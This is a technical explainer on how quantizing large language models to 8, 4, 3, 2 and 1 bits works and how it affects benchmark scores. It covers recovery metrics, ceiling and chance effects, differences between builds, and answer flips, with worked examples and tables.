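# Quantized language models: how lower precision changes benchmark results, and whether those results describe deployed models

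## How quantization works and how a model's answers are scored

Quantization makes a neural network smaller and cheaper to run by storing its numbers, or calculating with them, in fewer bits. A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. For years developers mostly published models in BF16 or FP16, which use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (Fayyaz, 2026) puts the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, at roughly 15 GB of graphics memory. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives 159.4 GB for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion weights and is no longer considered large. Fewer bits also save time because most of a graphics processor's work is reading weights from memory and multiplying them by inputs, as Together AI, a company that hosts open models,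 explains in its documentation.

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which makes nearly every stored weight slightly wrong, and the errors carry through to the model's answers. People usually measure the effect by running the original and the quantized copy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. What this comparison can show depends on the rounding method and on how the tester turns the model's output into a score.

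### Rounding a weight to a grid

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, takes a group of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, finds the largest in absolute size and lays an evenly spaced grid between minus that value and plus that value. The spacing of the grid is the scale factor $s$. With $b$ bits per weight, the symmetric version of the rule is

$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{\,b-1}-1}, \qquad q_i = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = s\,q_i .$$

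The file stores the small integers $q_i$ and one copy of $s$ for the whole group. When the model runs, the software multiplies each $q_i$ by $s$ to get $\hat{w}_i$, which differs from the original weight by at most half of $s$.

When the weights 0.70, -0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 are quantized to 4 bits, the scale is the largest absolute value divided by $2^3 - 1 = 7$, which is 0.1. The stored integers are 7, -3, 1 and 0, and the weights come back as 0.70, -0.30, 0.10 and 0. Adding an outlier of 7.0 to the group raises the scale to 1.0. The first weight then comes back as 1, which is 43% too high, and the other three come back as 0.

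Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, a large comparison of quantized Llama models, write the rule in an asymmetric form, which stretches the grid from the smallest weight in the group to the largest:

$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^{\,b}-1}, \qquad q_i = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i - w_{\min}}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = w_{\min} + s\,q_i .$$

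The minimum acts as a "zero point", which the file has to store along with the scale. For the four original weights, the spacing shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.067, and 0.04 comes back as 0.027 instead of 0. An outlier of 7.0 in the group still distorts the small weights, with 0.12 and 0.04 both coming back as 0.18.

An outlier makes rounding less accurate only within its own group, so smaller groups limit the damage, but they need more scales. If 128 weights share a 16-bit scale, the scale adds 16/128 of a bit per weight, and a "4-bit" model uses 4.125 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it uses 4.5. The average over a whole file is higher still, because builders usually keep some parts at higher precision. *QuantForge* (2026), a method for 4-bit rounding, does this for the embeddings, the normalization layers and the output layer.

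Quantization can change individual weights substantially, even in a careful build. Phala Cloud's *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8*, a copy of a large Chinese model, stores part of its weights as 4-bit integers in groups of 128. The root-mean-square rounding error in those weights is 10.8 to 13%. Errors of that size need not ruin the model, since each output adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel, but the copy is not numerically identical to the original.

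### What gets rounded, and into which number format

Builders can quantize three kinds of number. The weights are the easiest because they stay fixed after training. Activations, the intermediate results that the model computes for each input, are harder. Kurtić and colleagues cite earlier work that found activation values up to 100 times larger than the average, a more extreme case of the 7.0 example. The third kind is the key-value cache, the attention data for earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) that a server stores to avoid recomputing it.

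A common shorthand gives the number of bits for weights, then for activations. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, so only the weights lose precision. W8A8 means 8 bits for both, which lets the processor multiply in 8 bits. Kurtić and colleagues gave each output channel of a weight matrix its own scale in their W8A8 builds and computed a new scale for each token's activations. Accuracy still dropped noticeably with 8-bit integers at the 70-billion-parameter size, so they added SmoothQuant, which shifts part of the activations' spread onto the weights, because weights tolerate rounding better.

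The shorthand leaves out the precision of the cache, which can be set when the server is launched. The Korean company VESSL, for example, sets the cache to an 8-bit format on the command line in the serving instructions for its *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*. Two servers can therefore load identical files but run at different precisions.

Number formats differ in how they space their values. Integer formats such as INT8 and INT4 space them evenly. A floating-point format splits its bits into a sign, an exponent and a significand (the digits). More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give more accurate digits. Rose illustrates this with the 32-bit float, which has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 significand bits. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has a wider range and less accurate digits. FP8 has two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their numbers of exponent and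 significand bits.

The usual 4-bit floating-point code is E2M1, which can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a sign. The gaps between values widen as the magnitudes increase. *QATFactory* (2026), a paper on training software for low-precision models, describes MXFP4, an open industry format that puts these codes in blocks of 32 with one shared 8-bit scale. The scale must be a power of two, and the format uses 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses the same codes in blocks of 16, with an 8-bit floating-point scale for each block and another scale for the whole tensor (the array of weights), for a total of about 4.5 bits per weight.

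Under the standard rule for choosing the power of two, the four example weights get an MXFP4 scale of 0.125 and are reconstructed as 0.75, -0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. INT4 reproduced the two larger weights more accurately, but MXFP4 kept the smallest from rounding to zero. With the 7.0 outlier included, the scale is 1, the four weights become 0.5, -0.5, 0 and 0, and the outlier itself drops to 6, the largest value on the grid. Neither format is more accurate for every weight, so the number of bits alone does not determine the error.

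### Rounding after training and during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) starts from a finished model. Plain round-to-nearest needs no data, and Kurtić and colleagues used it for FP8. At 4 bits, most builders use a calibration set, a small sample of text they run through the model to see which errors matter. *QuantForge* uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

GPTQ and AWQ are the two best-known calibrated methods. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in steps, and after each step it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel part of the error in the layer's output. AWQ uses the activations to find the weight channels that matter most, then rescales those channels before rounding so that they lose less precision. The llama.cpp formats come from an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, which uses files with the extension GGUF. One of these formats, Q4_K, groups 256 weights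 into a super-block of eight sub-blocks and gives each 32-weight sub-block its own scale and offset, according to *QATFactory*.

The text used to calibrate a quantized model can affect its accuracy. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens sufficed for the 8-bit integer version of the 8-billion-parameter model, but at 4 bits they lowered accuracy and a proper dataset was needed. Phala Cloud calibrated its copy of GLM-5.3 on transcripts of coding agents because it expected the model to do that kind of work. Two files labeled "INT4 AWQ" can therefore behave differently, so a benchmark score applies only to the build that was tested.

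Quantization-aware training (QAT) applies rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the procedure. On the forward pass, the software rounds the weights to MXFP4 and converts them back, so the model's predictions include the rounding error. The backward pass works out how to change each weight, but a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and training would stall. The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating the rounding as the identity function and passing the gradient on unchanged. The underlying weights change in small steps, and occasionally one crosses a rounding boundary and rounds to a different grid point.

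*InfiX-V1* applies this rounding only to the routed experts. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts hold most of the weights, so rounding them alone provides most of the memory savings.

### What "full precision" means for models released at low precision

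Comparing a quantized copy with "the original" was straightforward when the original was a 16-bit file. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the model's hardware, notes that no open large model before DeepSeek-V3 had used FP8, an 8-bit number format, in training. Several of the largest open models of 2026 have no 16-bit release, or have one that is not the default.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company used quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward (the stage after pre-training, in which a model learns from example answers), with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit MXFP8 activations. Only the routed experts are in 4 bits. The attention layers, shared experts and routers stay at higher precision, according to the company's technical report, as quoted by users in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging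 Face page. VESSL checked all 249,694 weight tensors in the release and found the same division. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a community conversion, hudabey counts 2.72 trillion weights in the routed experts. These take about 1.4 TB in MXFP4, compared with about 5.4 TB at 16 bits.

A user on Hugging Face asked when the BF16 version of Kimi K3 would be released. None is available to download, so outsiders can't measure how much accuracy the model loses at 4 bits and have to use the released 4-bit file as the reference model.

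DeepSeek-V4 uses a mix of precisions that changes between training stages. DeepSeek's model card lists the base models, which are only pre-trained, as FP8 mixed, and the finished models as FP4 and FP8 mixed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes the difference to post-training, which introduces 4-bit rounding for the expert weights and part of the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. The optimizer keeps 32-bit master weights, which the software rounds to FP4 and then converts to FP8 for calculation. The conversion from FP4 to FP8 is lossless if the scales within a block are close enough together, and DeepSeek checked that they are. When the model generates text, in reinforcement learning or in service, DeepSeek runs the FP4 weights themselves so that training samples match deployment.

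DeepSeek-V4 was pre-trained in FP8 and the 4-bit stage came only afterwards, so Together AI's description of the model as trained natively in FP4 is imprecise. Together AI also concludes that there is "no quality gap to close", which is true only in the narrow sense that a provider serving the released file adds no further weight rounding. Nobody outside DeepSeek can test whether a 16-bit version would have been better.

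The plain name of a model doesn't reliably indicate its precision. The main Hugging Face repository for *GLM-5.3*, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is tagged "fp8", whereas the previous model released under the plain name was a BF16 file, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. Phala Cloud also refers to a separate BF16 master of GLM-5.3, and made its 4-bit copy from that to avoid rounding the experts twice. A study of this model needs to state whether it measured loss against the FP8 release or the BF16 master, because these are different quantities.

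| Model | Main release | Higher-precision release |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Routed experts in MXFP4, the rest higher | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Experts in FP4, most other weights in FP8 | None listed on the model card |
| GLM-5.3 | FP8 | BF16 master, according to Phala Cloud |

People also quantize these releases again. VESSL converted Kimi K3's experts from MXFP4 in blocks of 32 to INT4 in groups of 128, which keeps the weights at a nominal 4 bits but changes the values they can be rounded to. AMD's *Kimi-K3-Quark-MXFP4-AttnFP8* also rounds the shared experts and the activations to 4 bits, and uses FP8 for attention. "Kimi K3 in MXFP4" describes both Moonshot's release and AMD's, so the format name alone doesn't identify which build a hosting company runs.

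### From probabilities to a label

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A classification task asks for one label from a fixed list, such as "threat" or "harmless". Testers use these probabilities to choose a label in one of two ways.

One is to compare the allowed labels directly. The tester computes how probable the model finds each label as a continuation of the prompt $x$. For a label $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$ that is

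$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and the label with the highest value wins. This always produces a valid label and involves no chance. It does penalize labels that run to several tokens, since each token adds another negative term, so testers often divide by length or give every option a single letter. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

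The other way is to let the model write and then search the text for a label. This is closer to how people use chat models, but the score also depends on choices unrelated to the weights. The model may name two labels or none, and the tester has to decide whether to count an unreadable answer as wrong or exclude it. The software may always pick the most probable token or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (a temperature of 1.0). Moonshot AI reports Kimi K3's results at that temperature. The model always reasons before it answers, so its label comes at the end of a long text, and rounding can change any token before the label and thereby alter the text that follows.

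The same benchmark can be scored by having the model generate answers or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Testers often compare probabilities for MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests, but Kurtić and colleagues had their models generate answers to match Meta's prompts and baseline scores. If a quantized model is scored by one method and a full-precision model by the other, their scores will differ for reasons besides quantization. VESSL compares the results of its Kimi K3 copy with Moonshot's published figures and similarly warns that the two test set-ups are not identical, so part of any gap may come from the set-ups.

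With either method rounding shifts the probabilities first, and the label changes only if the shift is enough to overturn the model's first choice.

### Accuracy, recall, precision and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right. Some leaderboards adjust it for guessing. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Kurtić and colleagues used, subtracts the score expected from random guessing and rescales the remainder to a range of 0 to 100. On a test with four options, a raw accuracy of 40% becomes 20, and a raw loss of 3 points becomes a loss of 4.

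Accuracy counts every item equally, so common classes dominate it. The other measures look at one class at a time. Recall is the share of items truly in a class that the model labels as that class. Precision is the share of items the model puts in a class that truly belong there. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

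Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a tester has 100 messages, of which 10 are threats and 90 are harmless. The reference model labels 8 messages as threats and is right about 6. A quantized copy gives the same answers except on 2 of those 6, which it labels harmless.

| Measure | Reference model | Quantized copy |
|---|---|---|
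| Accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| Recall of threats | 60% | 40% |
| Precision of threats | 75% | 67% |
| F1 of threats | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| F1 of harmless messages | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Accuracy falls by 2 points, although the quantized copy misses a third of the threats that the reference model caught. Macro-F1 reflects this loss, but it is also sensitive to small changes. Two changed answers were enough to move it by 9 points because ten messages make up half the score.

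## How much average benchmark scores fall at each precision

Published comparisons usually express the effect of quantization as recovery, the quantized model's score as a percentage of the reference model's score:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{quantized}}}{s_{\text{reference}}} .$$

A model that falls from 80% to 78% has a recovery of 97.5%. With several benchmarks, the figure also depends on how the tester averages them. *Replay the Curvature* (2026), a paper on 4-bit rounding, weights each benchmark $d$ by its number of questions $n_d$:

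$$R_{\text{w}} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d n_d\, s_d^{\text{quantized}}}{\sum_d n_d\, s_d^{\text{reference}}} .$$

Suppose a quantized model keeps its 80% on a test of 1,000 questions but falls from 60% to 45% on a test of 50. Its recovery is 99.1% if every question counts equally, but 89.3% if the two tests do. Recoveries slightly above 100% are also common, and usually mean only that a few answers happened to change from wrong to right.

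### Eight bits and four bits

In the largest comparison, published in November 2024, Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers general knowledge, school mathematics and language understanding, average recovery was 99.75% for the 8-bit builds and 99.36% for the builds with 4-bit weights. Some builds lost more on the second version, which has harder questions.

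| Recovery (%) | First version: 8B | 70B | 405B | Second version: 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 weights and activations | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100.1 | 101.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| INT8 weights and activations | 100.3 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 101.5 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| INT4 weights only | 98.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 98.9 |

The weakest result on the first leaderboard was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The 4-bit 8B build fell from 54.5 to 52.8, a recovery of 96.9%. On the second leaderboard, the same build recovered only 83.2% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but this was a drop of 1.3 points from a reference score of 7.6. Because such low scores make recovery unreliable, Kurtić and colleagues also looked separately at tasks on which the reference model scored above 40. The lowest recovery on those tasks was 97.8%, for the INT8 build of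 the 405B model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This cut-off makes the results look slightly better because it excludes the hardest mathematics problems, on which the same INT8 build fell from 38.9 to 35.8, the largest drop in points on either leaderboard.

Results on practical tasks were similar. Average recovery on coding tests was 99.9% at 8 bits and 98.9% at 4 bits. Kurtić and colleagues also tested small reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, sampling 20 answers per question to reduce random variation in the scores. At 4 bits, the model with 32 billion weights recovered 99.5% of its original score, while the score of the model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 50.0 to 46.8, a recovery of 93.5%.

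FP8 also barely changes the average scores of two newer models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares FP8 with BF16 on 32 benchmarks. FP8 scored 0.06 points higher on average, with 17 scores higher and 15 lower. The comparison excludes IFBench, an instruction-following test, because 11.7% of the FP8 responses and 10.3% of the BF16 responses were empty. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights from the company Reflection. Its FP8 copy scored 0.03 points higher than BF16 on average over 22 benchmarks.

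Beam's 4-bit copy, in NVFP4, scored an average of 0.45 points lower than the BF16 version. Reflection warns that sampling alone can move a score by 1 or 2 points, so no single benchmark can show whether the loss is real. But the copy scored lower on 16 benchmarks and higher on only 4. If the two versions were equally good and the benchmarks independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 85 comparisons, so the small loss is probably real. Reflection also quantized the model cautiously, rounding only the experts to 4 bits and leaving the attention layers in BF16.

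In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał (2026) tested one Alibaba reasoning model at precisions from 16 bits down to 1. He used llama.cpp files made by Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models. He ran three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each; IFBench; and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gives a coding agent 89 tasks at a command line. He first checked that the 16-bit (BF16) model reproduced the scores its developer had published.

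The 4-bit file showed no clear loss on any of the three benchmarks, though it takes up 17 GB instead of 55. On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning-length setting changed the score far more than rounding to 8 or 4 bits did. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so a pass rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points on either side. The matching scores there rule out a large drop but not a loss of a few points. No one can repeat most of the tests exactly, because Unsloth replaced the 2-, 4- and 8-bit files on August 19, a week before Migdał published his results.

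### Three bits and below

Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the rounding method. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, applied several methods to the same reasoning models, always with groups of 128 weights. The table shows the change in average score across six tests of mathematics, science, coding and mixed reasoning. HQQ needs no calibration data, and ParoQuant rotates pairs of weight channels to even out their sizes before rounding.

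| Change in points | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | Qwen3-30B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | -11.3 | not tested | +0.8 | not tested |
| GPTQ | -0.9 | -5.4 | -0.2 | -0.1 |
| AWQ | +0.7 | -26.8 | -0.7 | -6.4 |
| HQQ | -1.8 | -17.0 | +2.5 | -10.4 |
| ParoQuant | +0.4 | -6.1 | not tested | not tested |

Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between GPTQ and AWQ at 3 bits is much too large to dismiss. For the small model, AWQ was the best method at 4 bits and the worst at 3, so a ranking at one precision may not hold at the next.

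A good 3-bit build of a larger model can score close to the original. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ*, the model card for a 3-bit copy of the model that Migdał tested, reports a score of 91.41% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 89.90% for the original. The copy's lead is three questions out of 198 in a single run.

At 2 bits the losses are usually clear, but they do not appear on every test. Migdał's 2-bit file matched BF16 on IFBench, dipped slightly on GPQA Diamond and fell noticeably on Terminal-Bench. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports a larger difference between tests for Qwen3-8B, using two advanced 2-bit methods. The average over seven question-answering tests fell from 71.0 to 60.8 with one method and 63.7 with the other, or 86 to 90% of the original score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score fell from 64.0 to 2.4 and 7.9 respectively, so the model could barely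 write a working function.

Reasoning models at this precision also tend not to finish their answers. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* that 2-bit versions of Qwen3 often repeat themselves in loops, run out of their token allowance or never end their reasoning. A model that never reaches an answer usually gets no credit for the question.

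Migdał's 1-bit file scored about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and longer reasoning lowered its score. Migdał's *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly* reports a similar pattern for the earlier Qwen3.6 27B, whose factual recall fell little at first as precision decreased, then steeply.

Scores don't always collapse this way at 1 bit. PrismML's model card for its 1-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B, *Bonsai 27B gguf*, reports an average of 76.11 over 15 benchmarks, or 89.5% of the FP16 score. The model uses 1.125 bits per weight, which matches one bit for each weight plus a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. *ThinkBit* (2026) points out that PrismML has not published its training data or pipeline, so outsiders can compare the finished files but can't tell how much of the result comes from additional training.

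The contrast is more surprising because Unsloth's "1-bit" file, whose scores collapsed, is larger than PrismML's (6.2 GB versus 3.9 GB), though the base models and benchmarks differ. Unsloth's model takes up 55 GB at 16 bits. Based on file sizes, its "1-bit" version averages about 1.8 bits per weight, its "2-bit" version about 3.1, and its "4-bit" version about 4.9.

### Scores near chance and near the ceiling

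A benchmark can show a loss only if the reference model has something to lose on it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses among $k$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{k} .$$

On a multiple-choice test with $k$ options per question, quantization can lower accuracy only to $1/k$, the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, a reference model that scores 30% can lose only 5 points, and a quantized copy that guesses every answer still has a recovery of 83%. If the reference model had scored 90%, the same copy would have a recovery of 28%.

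Subtracting the guessing score, as the second Open LLM Leaderboard does, gives a quantized copy that only guesses a score of zero. But it makes the ratio of the copy's score to the original's unstable when the original scores close to chance. In the tests by Kurtić and colleagues, the 8B Llama model had an adjusted score of 3.7 on GPQA and its FP8 copy 5.7, a recovery of 156%. With four options per question, these scores correspond to raw accuracies of about 27.8% and 29.3%, so a difference of 1.5 points near the guessing level became an apparent improvement of more than half.

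Scores at chance also don't show how badly a model is damaged. In *LogbQuant*, Bohn, Dippold and colleagues (2026) rounded eight models to 4 bits with a single evenly spaced grid for each weight matrix. All eight scored between 23 and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B both scored 24.7%, but they differed widely in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was about 5,370 for Qwen3-0.6B and 241 for Qwen3-14B.

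Perfect scores cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a loss. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, FriendliAI's card lists 100% for both the original Qwen3.8 27B and the 3-bit copy. A copy that failed 5% of such questions on average would still get all 30 right about one time in five. The questions may also be so easy for the model that rounding weakens it without changing any final answer. Including such tests makes the average loss smaller. If both versions get perfect scores on half the benchmarks in a set, a loss of 4 points on the others lowers the overall average by 2.

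### Builds with the same number of bits

A bit width does not identify a build, and the differences between builds can be larger than the differences between precisions. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, a thesis on the energy use of quantized models, compared ten rounding methods with 32-bit originals. Phi 3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 85 of the 164 HumanEval problems at full precision. Its four 8-bit versions solved between 83 and 87. The six 4-bit versions were far apart:

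| 4-bit method | Problems solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 73 | 86% |
| AWQ | 71 | 84% |
| HQQ | 70 | 82% |
| TorchAO | 52 | 61% |
| Quanto | 47 | 55% |
| bitsandbytes NF4 | 28 | 33% |

The same six methods appeared to do no harm to Llama 2 7B, whose 4-bit versions solved between 18 and 22 problems. But that model solved only 19 at full precision, so its score had little room to fall. The models in the thesis are old, so its percentages are a poor guide to how much a current model's score would fall. The spread among methods is more useful, since Lian and colleagues found a similar spread in newer models.

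Changing only the grid can affect scores just as much. Bohn and colleagues replaced their evenly spaced grid with a logarithmic one, which places more of its values near zero, where most weights lie. Qwen3-14B's MMLU score rose from 24.7% to 73.0%, still at 4 bits and with the same calibration procedure. Most 4-bit builds avoid such low scores by quantizing weights in small groups, which limits the damage from outliers.

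Scores also vary within a single format, depending on the quantization method and how it is tuned. Lee and colleagues reported that an INT8 build of the 405B Llama model scored 10 points below the FP8 build on the second leaderboard. Kurtić and colleagues reduced that gap to 0.7 points with better tuning. They also found that GPTQ and AWQ builds of the 8B model scored within a quarter of a point of each other on the academic tests, but on HumanEval AWQ scored 63.0, compared with 67.1 for GPTQ and 67.3 for the original model.

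Two builds that both fit the description "Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits" got different results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The GPTQ build lost nothing, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a loss of 3.8 points for an NVFP4 build. The NVFP4 figure comes from only 200 questions and a different test set-up, and the paper limits it to one file and one set of software.

Careful quantization recipes tend to give similar average scores. Reflection tried four ways of producing an NVFP4 copy of Beam from the same data, and the typical benchmark score differed by less than 0.4% between them. Individual scores varied by up to 3.2 points, so the company chose the recipe by comparing each copy's token probabilities with those of the BF16 model.

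Some public files fail almost completely. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files of models that can write code, all from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven files solved at most 6 of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter checks, although higher-precision files of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit files of models with no more than 4 billion weights, and they produced text at normal speed. Asked for a simple function, one wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of it, but no working code.

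Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights without calibration. The quantized weights matched those in the library, so the failures on those models came from the recipe and not from corrupted files. Adding an importance matrix, llama.cpp's form of calibration, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero to between 76 and 113 solved problems at three of its four failing levels, compared with 132 for the library's 4-bit file. Patodiya's calibrated 2-bit builds solved more problems (at least 106) than the calibrated 3-bit builds (at most 89).

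The 1.5-billion-weight version of the same model, quantized to 2 bits with the uncalibrated recipe, still passed 13 of Patodiya's 15 screening problems. These were easy problems that working files had all solved before. On 49 other problems, the 2-bit file solved only 10, compared with 28 for a 4-bit file. The screening problems revealed a total failure in the earlier case but did not reveal this serious decline, which is another example of the ceiling effect.

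Errors unrelated to rounding can also lower a score. Two community files of deepseek-coder-6.7B lacked the template that formats a user's request, and solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems. With the correct template, they solved 98 and 101. Anyone comparing the files with the original model could easily have blamed the low scores on quantization.

Even the bit count in a file's name can be wrong. Ollama's "q2_K" format packs weights in blocks of 256, but the rows of the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder are 896 weights wide, so they don't divide evenly into blocks. The software uses 4-bit types for many of the matrices instead, and the model's files labeled 2-bit and 3-bit use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. Patodiya recommends that libraries publish the effective number of bits per weight, the recipe and any calibration data with each file.

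## Why individual answers change when the score does not

A benchmark score shows how many questions a model answered correctly, but not which ones. Suppose a reference model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its quantized copy gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 38 of the 300 that the reference model missed. The score falls only from 70% to 69.8%, even though 78 answers changed between right and wrong.

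| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Reference wrong | 38 | 262 | 300 |
| Total | 698 | 302 | 1,000 |

Accuracy barely moves, from 70.0% to 69.8%, although 78 answers changed between right and wrong. Each of these is a flip, and the flip rate is 7.8%. For $L$ losses and $G$ gains among $N$ questions,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G-L}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{G+L}{N}.$$

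Losses and gains offset each other in the change in accuracy, but both add to the flip rate. With 38 losses and 40 gains, the flip rate would be the same and accuracy would rise to 70.2%. In 2024, Li and colleagues saw accuracy rise after quantization. A significance test on the numbers of losses and gains can show whether chance would explain such a rise.

The same two scores can be consistent with very different numbers of flips. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness agreement as the share of questions that both versions answer correctly, which is 66.0% in the example. It proves that if both versions have accuracy $\alpha$, agreement can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ and $\alpha$. By the same reasoning, accuracies of 70.0% and 69.8% allow agreement anywhere from 39.8% to 69.8%, which corresponds to a flip rate from 60.2% down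 to 0.2%. Testers have to compare the answers question by question to find the actual flip rate.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure of quantized models. They mostly tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models, and their main comparison covers six quantization schemes and seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the 16-bit model's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, left nearly all the answers unchanged.

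The flips that Dutta and colleagues count exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Churn includes them because it is the share of items whose answer changes at all. On MMLU, adding the wrong-to-wrong changes would raise their figures by 43%. At that rate, the example would have about 34 such changes in addition to its 78 flips, for a churn of 11.2%.

### Near-ties and the balance of gains and losses

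Random changes would cause more losses than gains, so it is odd that the two nearly match. A good model has more right answers than wrong ones, and on a four-option question only one of the three other options can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If 5% of the answers in the example changed at random, the copy would lose 35 right answers and change 15 wrong ones, of which about 5 would become right. Accuracy would fall by 3 points.

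Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap between the model's first and second choices. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the reference model's scores for those two choices, and let quantization change them by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. As *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) sets out, their order reverses exactly when

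$$\Delta_2 - \Delta_1 > s_1 - s_2 .$$

Suppose a model gives its top two options probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35. On a logarithmic scale, the margin between them is $\ln(0.40/0.35)$, or 0.13. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the combined shift of 0.2 reverses their order. The same shift would not change the order if the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, because that margin is 2.89. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Rodolà, 2026) shows that the first choice is certain to stay the same only if the margin exceeds twice the largest error in any score.

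Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones, so they change more often. The table gives average margins on MMLU, measured as differences in probability, and the percentage of right and wrong answers that changed in two kinds of 4-bit copy.

| Model | Margin, right answers | Margin, wrong answers | GPTQ: right changed | GPTQ: wrong changed | bitsandbytes: right changed | bitsandbytes: wrong changed |
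|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 9.3% | 15.3% | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 6.1% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 8.6% | 20.7% | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 5.8% | 18.4% | 6.0% | 19.4% |

The higher rate of change among wrong answers is not enough by itself to keep the score the same. At the bitsandbytes rates for Llama 2 70B, the model in the example would lose 35 right answers and change about 40 wrong ones. If a third of those 40 became right, the model would gain only about 13 right answers, too few to offset the 35 it lost.

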